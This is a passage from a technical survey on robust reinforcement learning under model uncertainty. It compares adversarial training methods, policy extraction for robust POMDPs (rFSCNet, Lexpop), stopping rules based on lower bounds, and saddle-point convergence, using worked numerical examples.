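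*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* replaces the price with a budget $\varepsilon$ on the KL divergence. It relies on a standard identity that turns the search over distributions $\mu$ into a search over a single temperature:

$$\min_{\mu:\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \| \hat T) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[V] \;=\; \max_{\kappa > 0} \left\{ -\kappa \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\left[e^{-V/\kappa}\right] - \varepsilon\kappa \right\}.$$

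For the three successors with values 10, 5 and 0, a temperature of 5 gives a divergence of 0.27. Meeting a budget of 0.1 requires a higher temperature of about 8.8, which gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53 and raises the worst-case value from 2.1 to 3.2. Always picking the worst of $m$ equally likely samples would be simpler, but its divergence is $\ln m$, so even with two samples it exceeds any budget below 0.69.

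Finding the best temperature from scratch at every training step would be slow, so a small network predicts it (in the paper, its inverse, $1/\kappa$) from the state and, optionally, the action. A bisection search then adjusts the prediction to satisfy the budget, and training penalizes the network whenever the divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$. Small errors in the prediction have little effect on the computed value because the expression in braces is flat near its maximum.

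However, the published loss trains the network to make that expression small, whereas the worst-case value is its *maximum*. Very high temperatures make the expression small, but the result does not correspond to any possible worst case. In the example, a temperature of 100 gives about $-5.1$, although no successor has a value below zero. The bisection search therefore has to lower temperatures that are too high as well as raise those that are too low.

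A second adversary chooses among simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass or friction. It scores each simulator by the average value of the states the policy reaches there in one step. It gives the simulators exponential weights, as EWoK does for next states, and another bisection search keeps these weights within a second KL budget. This adversary does not need random simulators, because deterministic ones with different masses already produce different next states. However, the program has to run many simulators from the same state, so each training step takes more computation.

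Both budgets limit the average severity of the adversary, but neither guarantees that the task stays possible. If one simulator has too little friction for the robot to walk, the second adversary will give it extra weight even though training there teaches the policy nothing. The designer has to exclude such simulators in advance. In the published algorithm, the first adversary only lowers the values used as training targets, while the policy collects its experience in the nominal environment. The policy may therefore get little practice in the states that a real disturbance would cause.

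### Keeping the task possible

A KL budget does not distinguish between states, but the same disturbance can be harmless in one state and fatal in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can recover from a strong push. On the bridge, the same push may make crossing impossible, and an agent that always falls gets no signal about how to improve. Attacks near the bridge can usefully teach the agent to avoid it if there is another way across, but they have to be weaker there if the bridge is the only way.

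Their solution is to limit the damage instead of the size of the disturbance. Let $Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)$ be the best achievable return after action $a$ in the nominal model, and $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best achievable return against the strongest adversary in the set. An attack is *$\alpha$-reward-preserving* if a policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right].$$

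With $\alpha = 0$ the adversary can use the entire set, and with $\alpha = 1$ it can do no damage at all.

For the two-route robot, the short route costs 3.5 in the nominal model and 5 in the worst case, so the attack can raise its cost to at most $5 - 1.5\alpha$. The limit for the long route is $4 - 0.25\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the limits are 4.1 for the short route and 3.85 for the long one, and the robot still learns to take the long route. With $\alpha = 0.9$, they are 3.65 and 3.775, and the robot learns to take the short route, whose worst-case cost is 5. The switch happens at $\alpha = 0.8$. A high $\alpha$ keeps training manageable but can produce a policy that does not minimize the worst-case cost, so the designer still has to evaluate the policy against the full uncertainty set.

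For large problems, Schott and colleagues separate an attack's direction from its strength. An existing attack method supplies the direction, such as which physical parameters to raise and which to lower. A critic network then predicts the return at each of 40 strengths, starting at the maximum and decreasing by a quarter each time. Their method picks the greatest strength that preserves enough return. Suppose the predicted return is 10 without an attack and 2 under constant attacks at the maximum strength of 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the return must stay at or above 6, halfway between the two. If the critic predicts 4 at a strength of 0.3, 5.5 at 0.225 and 6.3 at 0.169, the method picks 0.169.

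Two approximations weaken the guarantee. The definition refers to the best policy against each attack, which is unknown during training, so the critic uses a slightly delayed copy of the current policy instead. The program also draws the actual strength at random around the chosen one so that the critic trains on the full range, which makes some attacks too strong. In the experiments, Schott and colleagues let a few attacks exceed the maximum strength of the set because they found that occasional very hard attacks helped.

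There is little evidence so far that the method works for transition errors. In a small grid world, ordinary robust planning avoids the path to the goal because of the risk, while the version with $\alpha = 0.3$ reaches the goal, as intended. All the experiments with neural networks involve attacks on the agent's observations, and Schott and colleagues leave attacks on the transitions to future work.

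### Adversaries with a fixed menu

The simplest way to keep a learned adversary inside the set is to give it only permitted choices. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for adapting treatment to a patient's condition. In its simulator of advanced prostate cancer, the policy decides every month whether to give the drug abiraterone. Drug-sensitive cancer cells compete with resistant ones, so pausing treatment can keep enough sensitive cells alive to hold the resistant cells back.

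Two uncertain numbers govern the simulator, one for the strength of this competition and one for the cells' growth rates. Before training, Xie and colleagues draw 32 pairs of multipliers for these numbers from a distribution concentrated around 1. Each pair defines one possible model for the coming month. With probability $1-\rho$, the simulator picks one of the 32 at random, and with probability $\rho$ the adversary chooses. The resulting probabilities over the models form the set

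$$\left\{ (1-\rho)\,\tfrac{1}{32}\,\mathbf{1} + \rho\, q \;:\; q \text{ is a distribution over the 32 models} \right\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of 32 ones. Whatever the adversary's network outputs, the result is in the set, so the method needs no penalty or bisection search. The network only has to choose one model at a time, because the expected return is linear in that month's probabilities and mixing therefore gives the adversary no advantage.

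The parameter $\rho$ is the share of months that the adversary controls. At $\rho = 0.25$, the adversary controls about 16 of the 65 months in a full simulation. In the remaining months, the patient's cancer develops according to a random model from the list, so the policy usually has some chance to recover. At $\rho = 1$, the adversary can select the weakest competition every month, and pausing treatment may stop working altogether. The list limits how bad any single month can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a good policy exists. Xie and colleagues found that the best training value of $\rho$ depended on the conditions they expected the policy to face. Policies trained at 0.1 did best against weak adversaries, and those trained at 0.5 did best against strong ones.

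This adversary is dynamic, which suits a tumour that develops new forms of resistance during treatment. If a patient's parameters are unknown but constant, a search over fixed models would be more appropriate.

Learned adversaries also make evaluation less reliable. To test a policy, Xie and colleagues hold it fixed and train a new adversary against it. Like any search by simulation, this cannot rule out a worse result, and if the adversary's training stalls, a fragile policy looks robust. The designer can check for a weak adversary with little computation by comparing it with 32 trivial ones, each of which picks one fixed model whenever it has the choice. If any of these does more damage, the trained adversary is too weak, and the designer can use the trivial one instead. Xie and colleagues also test the policy on 32 new models to check whether its robustness depends on the particular list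 used in training.

### Comparing the methods

| Type of set | Selection method | Exact or approximate | What must be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals or other polytopes, separate for each state-action pair | Linear program on the robust values | Exact with one memory node if every action has positive probability; otherwise generally a heuristic | All possible transitions and their bounds; a finite-state controller |
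| Finite list of models | Quotient model and PAYNT (Galesloot and colleagues) | Exact for the list | Transitions and rewards of every model; a finite-state controller |
| KL ball around a simulator | Resampling of next states, EWoK (Wang and colleagues) | Approximate; limited by the number of samples | A random simulator that can draw repeatedly from one state |
| Soft KL penalty around a learned model | Second network that shifts the predictions (Herremans and colleagues) | Approximate; no fixed radius | Ordinary experience; a suitable penalty weight for the task |
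| KL budgets for next states and for simulators | Predicted temperature and exponential weights (*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*) | Approximate | Several simulators that can run from the same state |
| Any set with adjustable attack strength | Strongest attack that preserves enough return (Schott and colleagues) | Approximate; no deep-learning tests on transitions yet | A method for choosing the attack's direction; a critic trained across strengths |
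| Mixtures of a fixed list of models | Network that picks a model in a share of the steps (Xie and colleagues) | Approximate, but always inside the set | The list of models; a simulator that can switch between them |

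## Retraining the policy and deciding when to stop

The selected model is an ordinary POMDP, so any planner that produces finite-state controllers could retrain the policy on it. Many such planners need the number of memory nodes in advance, and some also need the links between them. Galesloot and colleagues avoid this by training a recurrent network, which learns what to remember, and then converting it into a controller. They call this version of pessimistic iterative planning rFSCNet.

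### One round of rFSCNet

The first round uses the nominal model. Every round has the same six steps:

1. Solve the current model approximately. The solution is a *supervision policy*, which serves as the network's teacher.
2. Simulate the teacher on this model 256 times, for up to 200 steps each. At every step, record the history so far and the teacher's action.
3. Train the network to predict the teacher's actions from the observations.
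4. Group the network's memory states into clusters, at most nine in the main experiments, and build a controller with one node per cluster.
5. Compute the controller's robust value over the whole uncertainty set, and save the controller if it is the best so far.
6. Select the next model with the linear program and return to step 1.

The teacher has access to the model's probabilities, so it can keep track of the belief state $b$. It plays the action with the lowest estimated cost $Q(b,a)$. One way to estimate this cost, called QMDP, assumes that the agent will know the state exactly after one more step:

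$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\left[C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\right],$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal cost with full observation. The alternative is the *fast-informed bound*, or FIB, which takes the next observation into account:

$$Q_{\text{FIB}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha^a(s), \qquad \alpha^a(s) = C(s,a) + \sum_z \min_{a'} \sum_{s':\,O(s')=z} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha^{a'}(s').$$

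Here the minimum allows only one next action for all next states that share an observation. Both estimates are fast to compute, which matters because one run solves up to 50 models.

A full set of simulations gives 51,200 training examples. The network is small, with a vector of 16 numbers as its memory and two layers of 32 neurons that turn this vector into action probabilities. It receives neither the belief nor the model's probabilities, so it has to learn to infer from the observations alone when the teacher would change its action.

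To build the controller, the program clusters the memory vectors from the simulations with k-means++. For each cluster and each observation, it runs the network for one step from the cluster's centre. The network's output gives the controller's action probabilities, and the cluster containing the new memory vector gives the controller's next node. The aircraft-avoidance task, with nine clusters and 37 observations, needs 333 steps. The program then deletes any node that the controller cannot reach.

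### Keeping the weights and replacing the data

The network keeps its weights from one round to the next but trains only on the newest simulations. Galesloot and colleagues found that this gave the most stable results, probably because teachers from different rounds can choose different actions for the same observation. For the two-route robot, the teacher takes the short route on the nominal model and the long route when $p = 0.4$ and $r = 0.1$, although the robot's first observation is the same in both cases. A network trained on equal amounts of both data sets would fit them best by taking each route half of the time, which has a robust value of 4.5. With only the new data, it learns to take the long route, which has a robust value of 4.

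Keeping the old weights does less harm, because much of what they encode is how to summarize a history, such as which turns the robot has taken. That skill remains useful when the probabilities change, and a network starting from random weights would have to relearn it in every round. Discarding the old data, however, can cause the network to unlearn a response it needed on an earlier model. The robust evaluation can reveal this because it covers the whole uncertainty set, but the next round corrects it only if the selected model requires that response again.

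### Imitation, reinforcement learning and gradient steps

The network could learn by reinforcement learning, through trial and error in the selected model, instead of imitating a teacher. Galesloot and colleagues decided against this because it ignores the known probabilities, typically needs many samples and may diverge when a neural network represents the policy. In an earlier version of their paper, they also say that it is unclear when to stop such training.

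Imitation has its own drawbacks. The network can hardly outperform its teacher, and it trains only on histories the teacher produces. If the network makes a mistake that the teacher would not, it may end up with a history unlike any in its training data.

Methods also differ in how far they move the policy before selecting a new model. rFSCNet solves each model from scratch, though the network's training may not reproduce the solution fully. Robust finite-memory policy gradients, the method of Galesloot and colleagues for finite lists of models, instead adjusts the controller's action and memory probabilities by ten small gradient steps. The method computes the gradient exactly from the model, and the steps shrink over time.

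Small steps help when the best robust policy is a compromise between models. In the earlier example with linked ditch probabilities, the short route costs $2 + 3w$ and the long route $4 - 0.5w$. Suppose the list has two models, $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. The best policy for $w = 0$ always takes the short route and has a robust value of 5. The best policy for $w = 1$ always takes the long route and has a robust value of 4. The best robust policy takes the short route with probability $1/7$ and has a robust value of 3.71. Gradient steps lower the probability of the short route when it is above $1/7$ and raise it when it is below, so the policy settles near the best mixture if the steps shrink.

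The exact gradient takes a lot of computation in large models because it involves every state. Hudák and colleagues ran the method on a drone task with 44,000 states and an obstacle task with 262,000. They had to reduce the controller to a single memory node because with more nodes the first iteration did not finish.

### A teacher that undervalues information

QMDP assumes that the agent will soon know the state, so it is a poor teacher when gathering information carries a penalty. Suppose a robot has to leave through one of two doors, and each is equally likely to be the open one. It can scan the doors from a distance, with a penalty of 2, or walk up to them, with a penalty of 1. Once it is close, it can no longer scan, and trying the wrong door adds a penalty of 10. The best plan is to scan and then walk, for a total penalty of 3.

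QMDP estimates the cost of walking immediately as 1, because it assumes the robot will know the right door when it arrives. It estimates the cost of scanning first as 3. The teacher therefore walks and guesses, which costs $1 + 5 = 6$ on average, and the network learns to do the same. More training doesn't help, because the network already copies its teacher correctly.

FIB makes the same mistake here. It computes $\alpha^a(s)$ separately for each current state, and each state already specifies which door is open. If the open door were chosen at random during the walk, FIB would correctly estimate the cost of walking as 6, while QMDP would still give 1. FIB accounts for uncertainty that arises in the next step but not for uncertainty the agent already has. This may be one reason Galesloot and colleagues saw no major difference between the two teachers.

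Their hardest task for rFSCNet was Intercept, in which the agent has to meet another robot before that robot leaves through one of two exits. The task depends on gathering information, and they suggest that the poor results could be because QMDP, the teacher, ignores the value of information. Any POMDP solver can replace QMDP. Heuristic search and Monte Carlo planning account for the value of information, but they take longer on each model.

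### Clustering errors and memory size

The evaluation and the linear program both use the extracted controller, so a bad extraction affects them as well as the final policy. Suppose a sign at the start shows whether the robot should turn left or right at a later fork, with both equally likely. With probability $q$ in $[0.2, 0.8]$ the robot reaches the fork, where a wrong turn costs 10. Otherwise it takes a detour that costs 3. The network remembers the sign and always turns correctly. But the clustering puts "left" and "right" into the same node, so the controller's turn doesn't depend on the sign and is wrong half the time.

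| Policy | Expected cost | At $q = 0.2$ | At $q = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | $3(1-q)$ | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Controller | $5q + 3(1-q)$ | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The evaluation gives 4.6, although the network's worst case is 2.4. The linear program then selects $q = 0.8$, the worst model for the controller but the best for the network. The next round trains the network on a model where it already does well, and the clustering error may remain.

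Simulating the network and the controller on the same model helps check the extraction. If the controller does much worse, the extraction caused the loss. In a task with moving obstacles, Hudák and colleagues found that the gap between the two grew as the network improved. When they replaced the extraction network's discrete memory with continuous memory, its performance matched the original policy's. The loss therefore came from the limit on memory, not from a failure to learn the policy.

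Galesloot and colleagues also tried a *quantized bottleneck network*, which compresses the memory vector into a few neurons, each limited to two or three values. Two three-valued neurons give up to nine nodes. The bottleneck's reconstruction error rose as the policy network's imitation error fell during training, so better-trained memory was harder to compress. Training the bottleneck together with the policy network avoids a separate compression step, but it was unstable and failed on two of the four tasks. Overall, k-means++ gave the best results.

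The designer still has to set a maximum number of nodes. In tests on two tasks, limits between 3 and 16 made little difference to rFSCNet's robust value. The main competitor, a 2021 method based on sequential convex programming (SCP), did much worse with 16 nodes. More nodes give SCP more variables to optimize at once, so it may get stuck in a poor local optimum. For rFSCNet with separate clustering, the limit doesn't affect the network's training within a round, but a larger controller takes longer to evaluate. The policy-gradient method sets its memory size by first solving a small sample of the models.

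### Lexpop: reinforcement learning with extraction

Hudák and colleagues use reinforcement learning in Lexpop, a framework that they presented in 2026. Its robust version works on finite lists of models and keeps a collection of the models selected so far:

1. Start with a few random models, usually six.
2. Train a recurrent network on the collection with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.
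3. Simulate the network and extract a finite-state controller from the recorded observations and actions.
4. Find the controller's worst model with PAYNT, add it to the collection, and return to step 2 with the same network.

Hudák and colleagues train the policy on 256 simulators in parallel and give each model 40 percent as many simulators as the model added after it. In a large collection of models, the newest gets about 154 simulators and the next ones get 61, 25, 10 and 4. Six rounds after its selection, a model's share is less than one simulator.

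Old models do less harm here than old data would in rFSCNet, because the network has no teacher to copy and can look for the policy with the best average result. If the collection contains the two-route robot's nominal model and the adversarial one, the newer model gets $5/7$ of the simulators. The average cost is then 4.57 on the short route and 3.93 on the long one, so the network learns to take the long route every time. But training still minimizes a weighted average rather than the worst case, so a rare but severe model can have too little influence once it is old.

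Depending on the task, Lexpop trains the policy for 200 to 400 PPO iterations at first, then for 25 to 150 after each new model. More iterations per round leave time for fewer rounds and can overfit the policy to particular models. Long training on changing tasks can also reduce a network's ability to learn, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Lexpop counters it with short rounds, adjusted optimizer settings and a small penalty on large weights.

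PPO trains on a slightly different objective from the one used in evaluation. The tasks have no discounting, but training without it was unstable, so Lexpop uses a discount factor of 0.995. At that rate, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its value. A factor of 0.99 changed the optimal solution significantly, and 0.999 made learning fail. Lexpop also adds artificial rewards for reaching the goal. The evaluation leaves out both changes, so the reported robust values refer to the original task.

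Lexpop offers two extraction methods, both of which use about a million simulated steps. Alergia, an algorithm from automata learning, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches if a statistical test finds that the network behaves similarly after them. Alergia determines the number of nodes itself, which can make the controller large. In the worst case, verification took six times as long as with the other method.

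The alternative is a *self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network* (SIG). This second network learns to copy the first one's actions, but its memory passes through a layer with one output per node. During training, the layer can mix several nodes, which lets gradients pass through it. A temperature parameter gradually brings each mixture closer to a single node. The program then reads off the controller by feeding the network every combination of node and observation. Unlike Alergia, SIG keeps its weights between rounds, which made extraction faster and more stable.

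Hudák and colleagues tried training SIG directly with PPO instead of copying, but the discrete memory hindered exploration and training converged much more slowly. Copying loses some performance. On a network-scheduling task with 117,000 states and a single known model, the recurrent network had an average reward of $-12.56$, compared with $-12.71$ for the SIG controllers and $-13.76$ for those from Alergia.

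### Returning the best controller

Retraining improves the controller on one model but may harm it on others, so the new controller can have a worse robust value than the previous one. Even a gradient step in the right direction for the worst model can raise the cost on another model above the cost on that one. rFSCNet and the policy-gradient method therefore return the controller with the best robust value from any round. Lexpop's published pseudocode returns the last controller, but storing the best one takes only one extra comparison per round.

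Choosing the controller with the lowest robust value from many rounds is safe if the evaluation is sound, because each value is an upper bound on its controller's worst-case cost and remains one after the selection. Choosing by lowest simulated cost usually makes the chosen controller look better than it is. Suppose 50 controllers all have a true expected cost of 5 on the short route with $p = 0.4$, and the designer estimates each cost from 1,000 trips. The lowest of the 50 estimates will be about 4.65 on average.

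### A stopping rule based on lower bounds

The models that the loop selects can show how much a better policy could still gain, which a preset target or a limit on the number of rounds (50 in the rFSCNet experiments) does not. The paper doesn't use the models for this purpose.

For any model $T$ in the uncertainty set, let $J^*(T)$ be the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve on it. Let $J_{\text{rob}}$ be the best possible worst-case cost, $\inf_\pi \sup_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} J(\pi, T')$. Every policy $\pi$ satisfies

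$$J^*(T) \;\le\; J(\pi, T) \;\le\; \sup_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} J(\pi, T').$$

The left inequality holds because no policy costs less than $J^*(T)$ on $T$, and the right one because $T$ is in the set. Since this is true for every policy, it is also true for the infimum over policies, so $J^*(T) \le J_{\text{rob}}$. The robust value of any controller is at least $J_{\text{rob}}$. Let $L$ be the highest lower bound found so far and $U$ the lowest robust value. Then

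$$L \;\le\; J_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; U,$$

and no policy, even one with unlimited memory, can improve the guaranteed cost by more than $U - L$. The loop can stop when this gap is smaller than any improvement the designer cares about.

In the two-route example, the nominal model gives $L = 3.5$ and the short route has $U = 5$, so the gap after the first round is 1.5. The next model has $p = 0.4$ and $r = 0.1$, and its best route costs 4, which raises $L$ to 4. The robust value of the long route is also 4, so the gap is zero, which certifies that the long route is optimal. If the solver had returned $r = 0.05$ for the unplayed long route, $L$ would have stayed at 3.5 and the rule would not have stopped the loop. This is another reason to give unplayed actions their own worst case.

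For a POMDP, $J^*(T)$ is usually too hard to compute, but any lower bound on it can be used instead. QMDP and FIB both provide one because they assume that the agent has more information than it does. Evaluating them at the initial belief therefore gives a valid $L$ with almost no extra computation, even when the policies they produce are bad. The same assumption can make the bound weak. In the example with the scan, both give 1, while the best plan has a cost of 3, so a gap of 2 would remain even if the loop had found the best plan.

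The optimal robust value with full observation is another lower bound, and the designer computes it only once. For the aircraft task it is 94.24, and rFSCNet's median result was 103.91, so no policy can lower that cost by more than about 9 percent. On Avoid, where the agent must keep away from patrols, the bound is 18.05 and the median is 18.29, so the cost can fall by at most 1.3 percent. On Intercept the two values are 16.99 and 47.82, but this gap is weak evidence that the policy can be improved, because full observation removes the main difficulty of the task. The bounds that Krale and colleagues developed for robust POMDPs could also serve as $L$.

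The gap may also remain because the selected models are too extreme. With the linked ditch probabilities, $w = 0$ gives a lower bound of 2 and $w = 1$ gives 3.5, but the best robust policy costs 3.71. The intermediate model $w = 4/7$ closes the gap because both routes then cost $26/7 \approx 3.71$. A linear program can miss such a model because it tends to return corners of the set. If the set is convex, the designer can also compute lower bounds for mixtures of the models from earlier rounds. For a finite list, the designer can instead draw a model at random at the start of each trip and find the lowest average cost that any policy can achieve. This is also a lower bound, because a policy's average cost over the models cannot exceed its worst-case cost.

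### Running times

The earlier version of the rFSCNet paper reports the following running times in seconds. The times for rFSCNet and the fixed-model baseline, which always trains on the nominal model, are averages over 20 runs of 50 rounds. These runs use the slowest configuration, with FIB as the teacher and the bottleneck network for extraction. In Evade, the remaining task, a robot must reach its destination without being caught by a faster pursuer.

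| Task | rFSCNet | Fixed nominal model | SCP, 3 nodes | SCP, 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 10,563 | 2,518 | 1,134 | 2,169 |
| Avoid | 9,988 | 12,778 | 2,168 | 6,218 |
| Evade | 5,158 | 1,282 | 873 | 3,674 |
| Intercept | 2,502 | 1,624 | 1,885 | 3,244 |

On the aircraft task, rFSCNet took almost three hours, or about 211 seconds per round, compared with 50 seconds for the baseline. The baseline doesn't have to select new models or solve them. Most of rFSCNet's time goes into the robust evaluation, so a faster evaluation method would help more than a faster network. Evaluation also tends to take longer for worse policies, so the difference between the methods varies, and on Avoid the baseline was slower than rFSCNet.

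SCP was faster than rFSCNet on three of the four tasks with either memory size, but its times don't include the total work of its parallel threads, whereas rFSCNet used one processor core per run. A designer who doesn't know the right memory size for SCP also has to try several. Running SCP with both 3 and 9 nodes takes 3,303 seconds on the aircraft task, less than a third of rFSCNet's time, but 5,129 seconds on Intercept, about twice rFSCNet's time.

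Lexpop's times come from different tasks and hardware. On single models with up to 520,000 states, training took about 23 minutes and extraction took 2 to 8 minutes on a laptop processor. The robust version ran for one hour per task.

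## Why the loop can find robust policies, and when it cycles

Training on a fixed model, on random models and on adversarial models minimizes three different quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fixed:}\quad & \min_\pi\; J(\pi, \hat T)\\
\text{random:}\quad & \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim D}\left[J(\pi, T)\right]\\
\text{robust:}\quad & \min_\pi\; \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\; J(\pi, T)
\end{aligned}$$

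Here $\hat T$ is the nominal model and $D$ is the distribution from which the designer draws random models. A policy can do well on the first two and still have a bad worst case. If the two-route robot trains on values of $p$ and $r$ drawn uniformly from their intervals, the short route has an average cost of 3.5 and the long route 3.75. The robot learns to take the short route, whose robust value is 5, and drawing more models doesn't change this.

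Random draws could also replace the linear program inside the loop, and would work well for a problem this small. The robot would retrain fully on one random model at a time and keep the policy with the best robust evaluation. A random model favours the long route when $p > r + 0.2$, which happens about 42 percent of the time, so five draws have a 93 percent chance of producing the robust policy.

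Random selection stops working when many uncertain quantities must all take suitable values in the same model. Suppose the robot passes ten forks, each with its own independent $p$ and $r$. Taking the long route every time has a worst-case cost of 40, compared with 50 for the short route. A random model favours the long route at all ten forks with probability $0.417^{10}$, or about 1 in 6,300, so 50 rounds have less than a 1 percent chance of producing one. Adversarial selection needs one round. Against a robot that always takes the short route, it sets all ten ditch probabilities to 0.4, and retraining then switches the robot to the long route everywhere.

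### The worst model gives a subgradient

There is also a more general argument for training on the current worst model. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\Phi(\theta) = \max_T J(\theta, T)$ its robust value, and $T_\theta$ a model that attains this maximum. Any other policy $\theta'$ costs at least as much in its own worst case as it does on $T_\theta$. If the cost on each model is linear in the parameters, with gradient $g$ on $T_\theta$, then

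$$\Phi(\theta') \;\ge\; J(\theta', T_\theta) \;=\; \Phi(\theta) + g \cdot (\theta' - \theta).$$

A vector $g$ that satisfies this inequality for every $\theta'$ is a *subgradient* of $\Phi$. It serves as a gradient for functions with kinks, which $\Phi$ has wherever the worst model changes. The gradient on the worst model is therefore a valid direction for the robust objective.

In particular, if $\theta^*$ is an optimal robust policy, the inequality gives $g \cdot (\theta - \theta^*) \ge \Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta^*)$. A step of size $\alpha$ against $g$ changes the squared distance to $\theta^*$ by at most

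$$-2\alpha\left[\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta^*)\right] + \alpha^2 \|g\|^2.$$

For a small enough $\alpha$, this is negative, so the policy gets closer to the optimum even if its robust value temporarily rises. The closer the policy is to the optimum, the smaller the step has to be, so the step sizes must shrink.

Gradients on other models come with no such guarantee. For a robot that takes the short route with probability $x$, the nominal cost has a slope of $3.5 - 3.75 = -0.25$, so training on the nominal model raises $x$. On the worst model the slope is $5 - 4 = 1$, so training on that model lowers $x$, as the robust objective requires. The argument needs a true worst model. If the selected model's cost falls short of the maximum by $\epsilon$, the right-hand side of the first inequality drops by $\epsilon$, and the direction is reliable only while the policy can still improve by more than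 $\epsilon$.

In a task with several decisions, the cost is not linear in the parameters, because earlier choices affect how often the later ones come up. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, point out that $\Phi$ is then neither convex nor differentiable, so ordinary subgradients may not exist. They show that it is still *weakly convex*, which means that the inequality holds after subtracting a penalty:

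$$\Phi(\theta') \;\ge\; \Phi(\theta) + g\cdot(\theta'-\theta) - \tfrac{\ell}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2, \qquad \ell = \frac{2\gamma |A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

With two actions, costs between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, $\ell$ is 3,600, so the inequality is informative only for policies very close to the current one.

With weak convexity alone, the search could stop at a poor policy. For fully observed problems with s-rectangular sets, Wang, Ho and Petrik therefore also show that the gap between a policy's robust value and the optimal one is at most a multiple of the slope of a smoothed version of $\Phi$. So the slope is zero only at an optimal policy, and small steps on near-worst models lead to one.

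Finite-memory controllers don't have this guarantee. Suppose a sign shows the robot which way to turn at a later fork, both directions are equally likely, and a wrong turn has a cost of 10. Let $u$ be how much more likely the controller is to enter its second memory node after a "right" sign than after a "left" one. Let $v$ be how much more likely it is to turn right from the second node than from the first. The expected cost is $5 - 5uv$. At $u = v = 0$ the cost is 5 and both slopes are zero, although the cost at $u = v = 1$ is 0. The slopes are zero because storing the sign in memory doesn't help unless the robot uses its memory to choose a turn, and vice versa. Random starting weights avoid this exact point, but other stationary points can be true local optima. Galesloot and colleagues therefore claim no global guarantee for robust finite-memory policy gradients.

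### Two models and a safe action

The subgradient argument applies to small steps. Pessimistic iterative planning instead solves each selected model and moves the policy all the way to the solution, which can fail even in a tiny problem. Suppose there are two possible models, A and B, and the agent chooses one of three actions:

| Action | Cost in A | Cost in B | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
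| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the loop starts by training on A, the policy is action 1. The worst model for action 1 is B, so the next policy is action 2. The worst model for action 2 is A, so the loop returns to action 1. Every policy it produces has a robust value of 10, so keeping the best one doesn't help. The safe action never appears because it is not the best choice in either model. Training on the average of A and B finds it immediately, so random training does better than adversarial training in this example.

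The loop would cycle even if it started from the safe action. Both models give that action a cost of 4, the selection returns one of them, and retraining replaces the safe action with action 1 or 2. The loop would still return the safe action at the end, but only because it saved the policy with the best robust value.

The cycle depends on the link between the two costs. An (s,a)-rectangular set would also contain a model in which actions 1 and 2 both cost 10. With such a set, the loop finds the safe action after one round if the selection gives unplayed actions their own worst case, as an earlier section recommends.

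### Saddle points

A policy $\pi^*$ and a model $T^*$ form a *saddle point* if each is a best response to the other:

$$J(\pi^*, T) \;\le\; J(\pi^*, T^*) \;\le\; J(\pi, T^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } T \in \mathcal{T},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of allowed policies. For the two-route robot, the long route and the model with $p = 0.4$ and $r = 0.1$ are a saddle point. Grand-Clément proves for robust MDPs that a saddle point exists exactly when the order of the players doesn't matter, that is, when

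$$\min_\pi \max_T J(\pi,T) = \max_T \min_\pi J(\pi,T).$$

The right-hand side is never larger than the left, because an agent that knows the model before choosing its policy has an advantage. With A and B, the left-hand side is 4 and the right-hand side is 0, since an agent that knows the model always has a free action. There is therefore no saddle point, so alternating best responses cannot settle on any pair.

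For fully observed problems with discounted rewards, Grand-Clément proves that a saddle point exists if the uncertainty set is compact, convex and s-rectangular. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, it must still be compact but doesn't have to be convex. The standard minimax theorem doesn't apply directly, because the return is neither concave in the policy nor convex in the model. But within a single state, with the values of later states held fixed, the return is linear in the action probabilities and in the transition probabilities. The theorem therefore applies to each state, and rectangularity allows the solutions for the separate states to be combined.

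The loop can fail to find a saddle point even when one exists. Suppose the set also contains every model between A and B, with costs of $10w$ for action 1, $10(1-w)$ for action 2 and 4 for the safe action, where $w$ is between 0 and 1. The safe action now forms a saddle point with any $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6. But the worst model is still $w = 1$ for action 1 and $w = 0$ for action 2, so the loop cycles as before. Grand-Clément notes that the model in a saddle point may have to come from the interior of the set, while the linear program tends to return corners.

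#### What memory and hidden states change

In Grand-Clément's two-model example from the first section, where the models swap the effects of two actions, the agent can guarantee a return of 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it. Even with memory, it falls short of the 4.74 it could get if it knew the model, because it needs one round to find out which model it is in.

Adding all the intermediate models to the set closes the gap but leaves the agent worse off. In the model halfway between the two, both actions lead to the good state half the time, so the agent learns nothing from experience and no policy gets more than 2.37.

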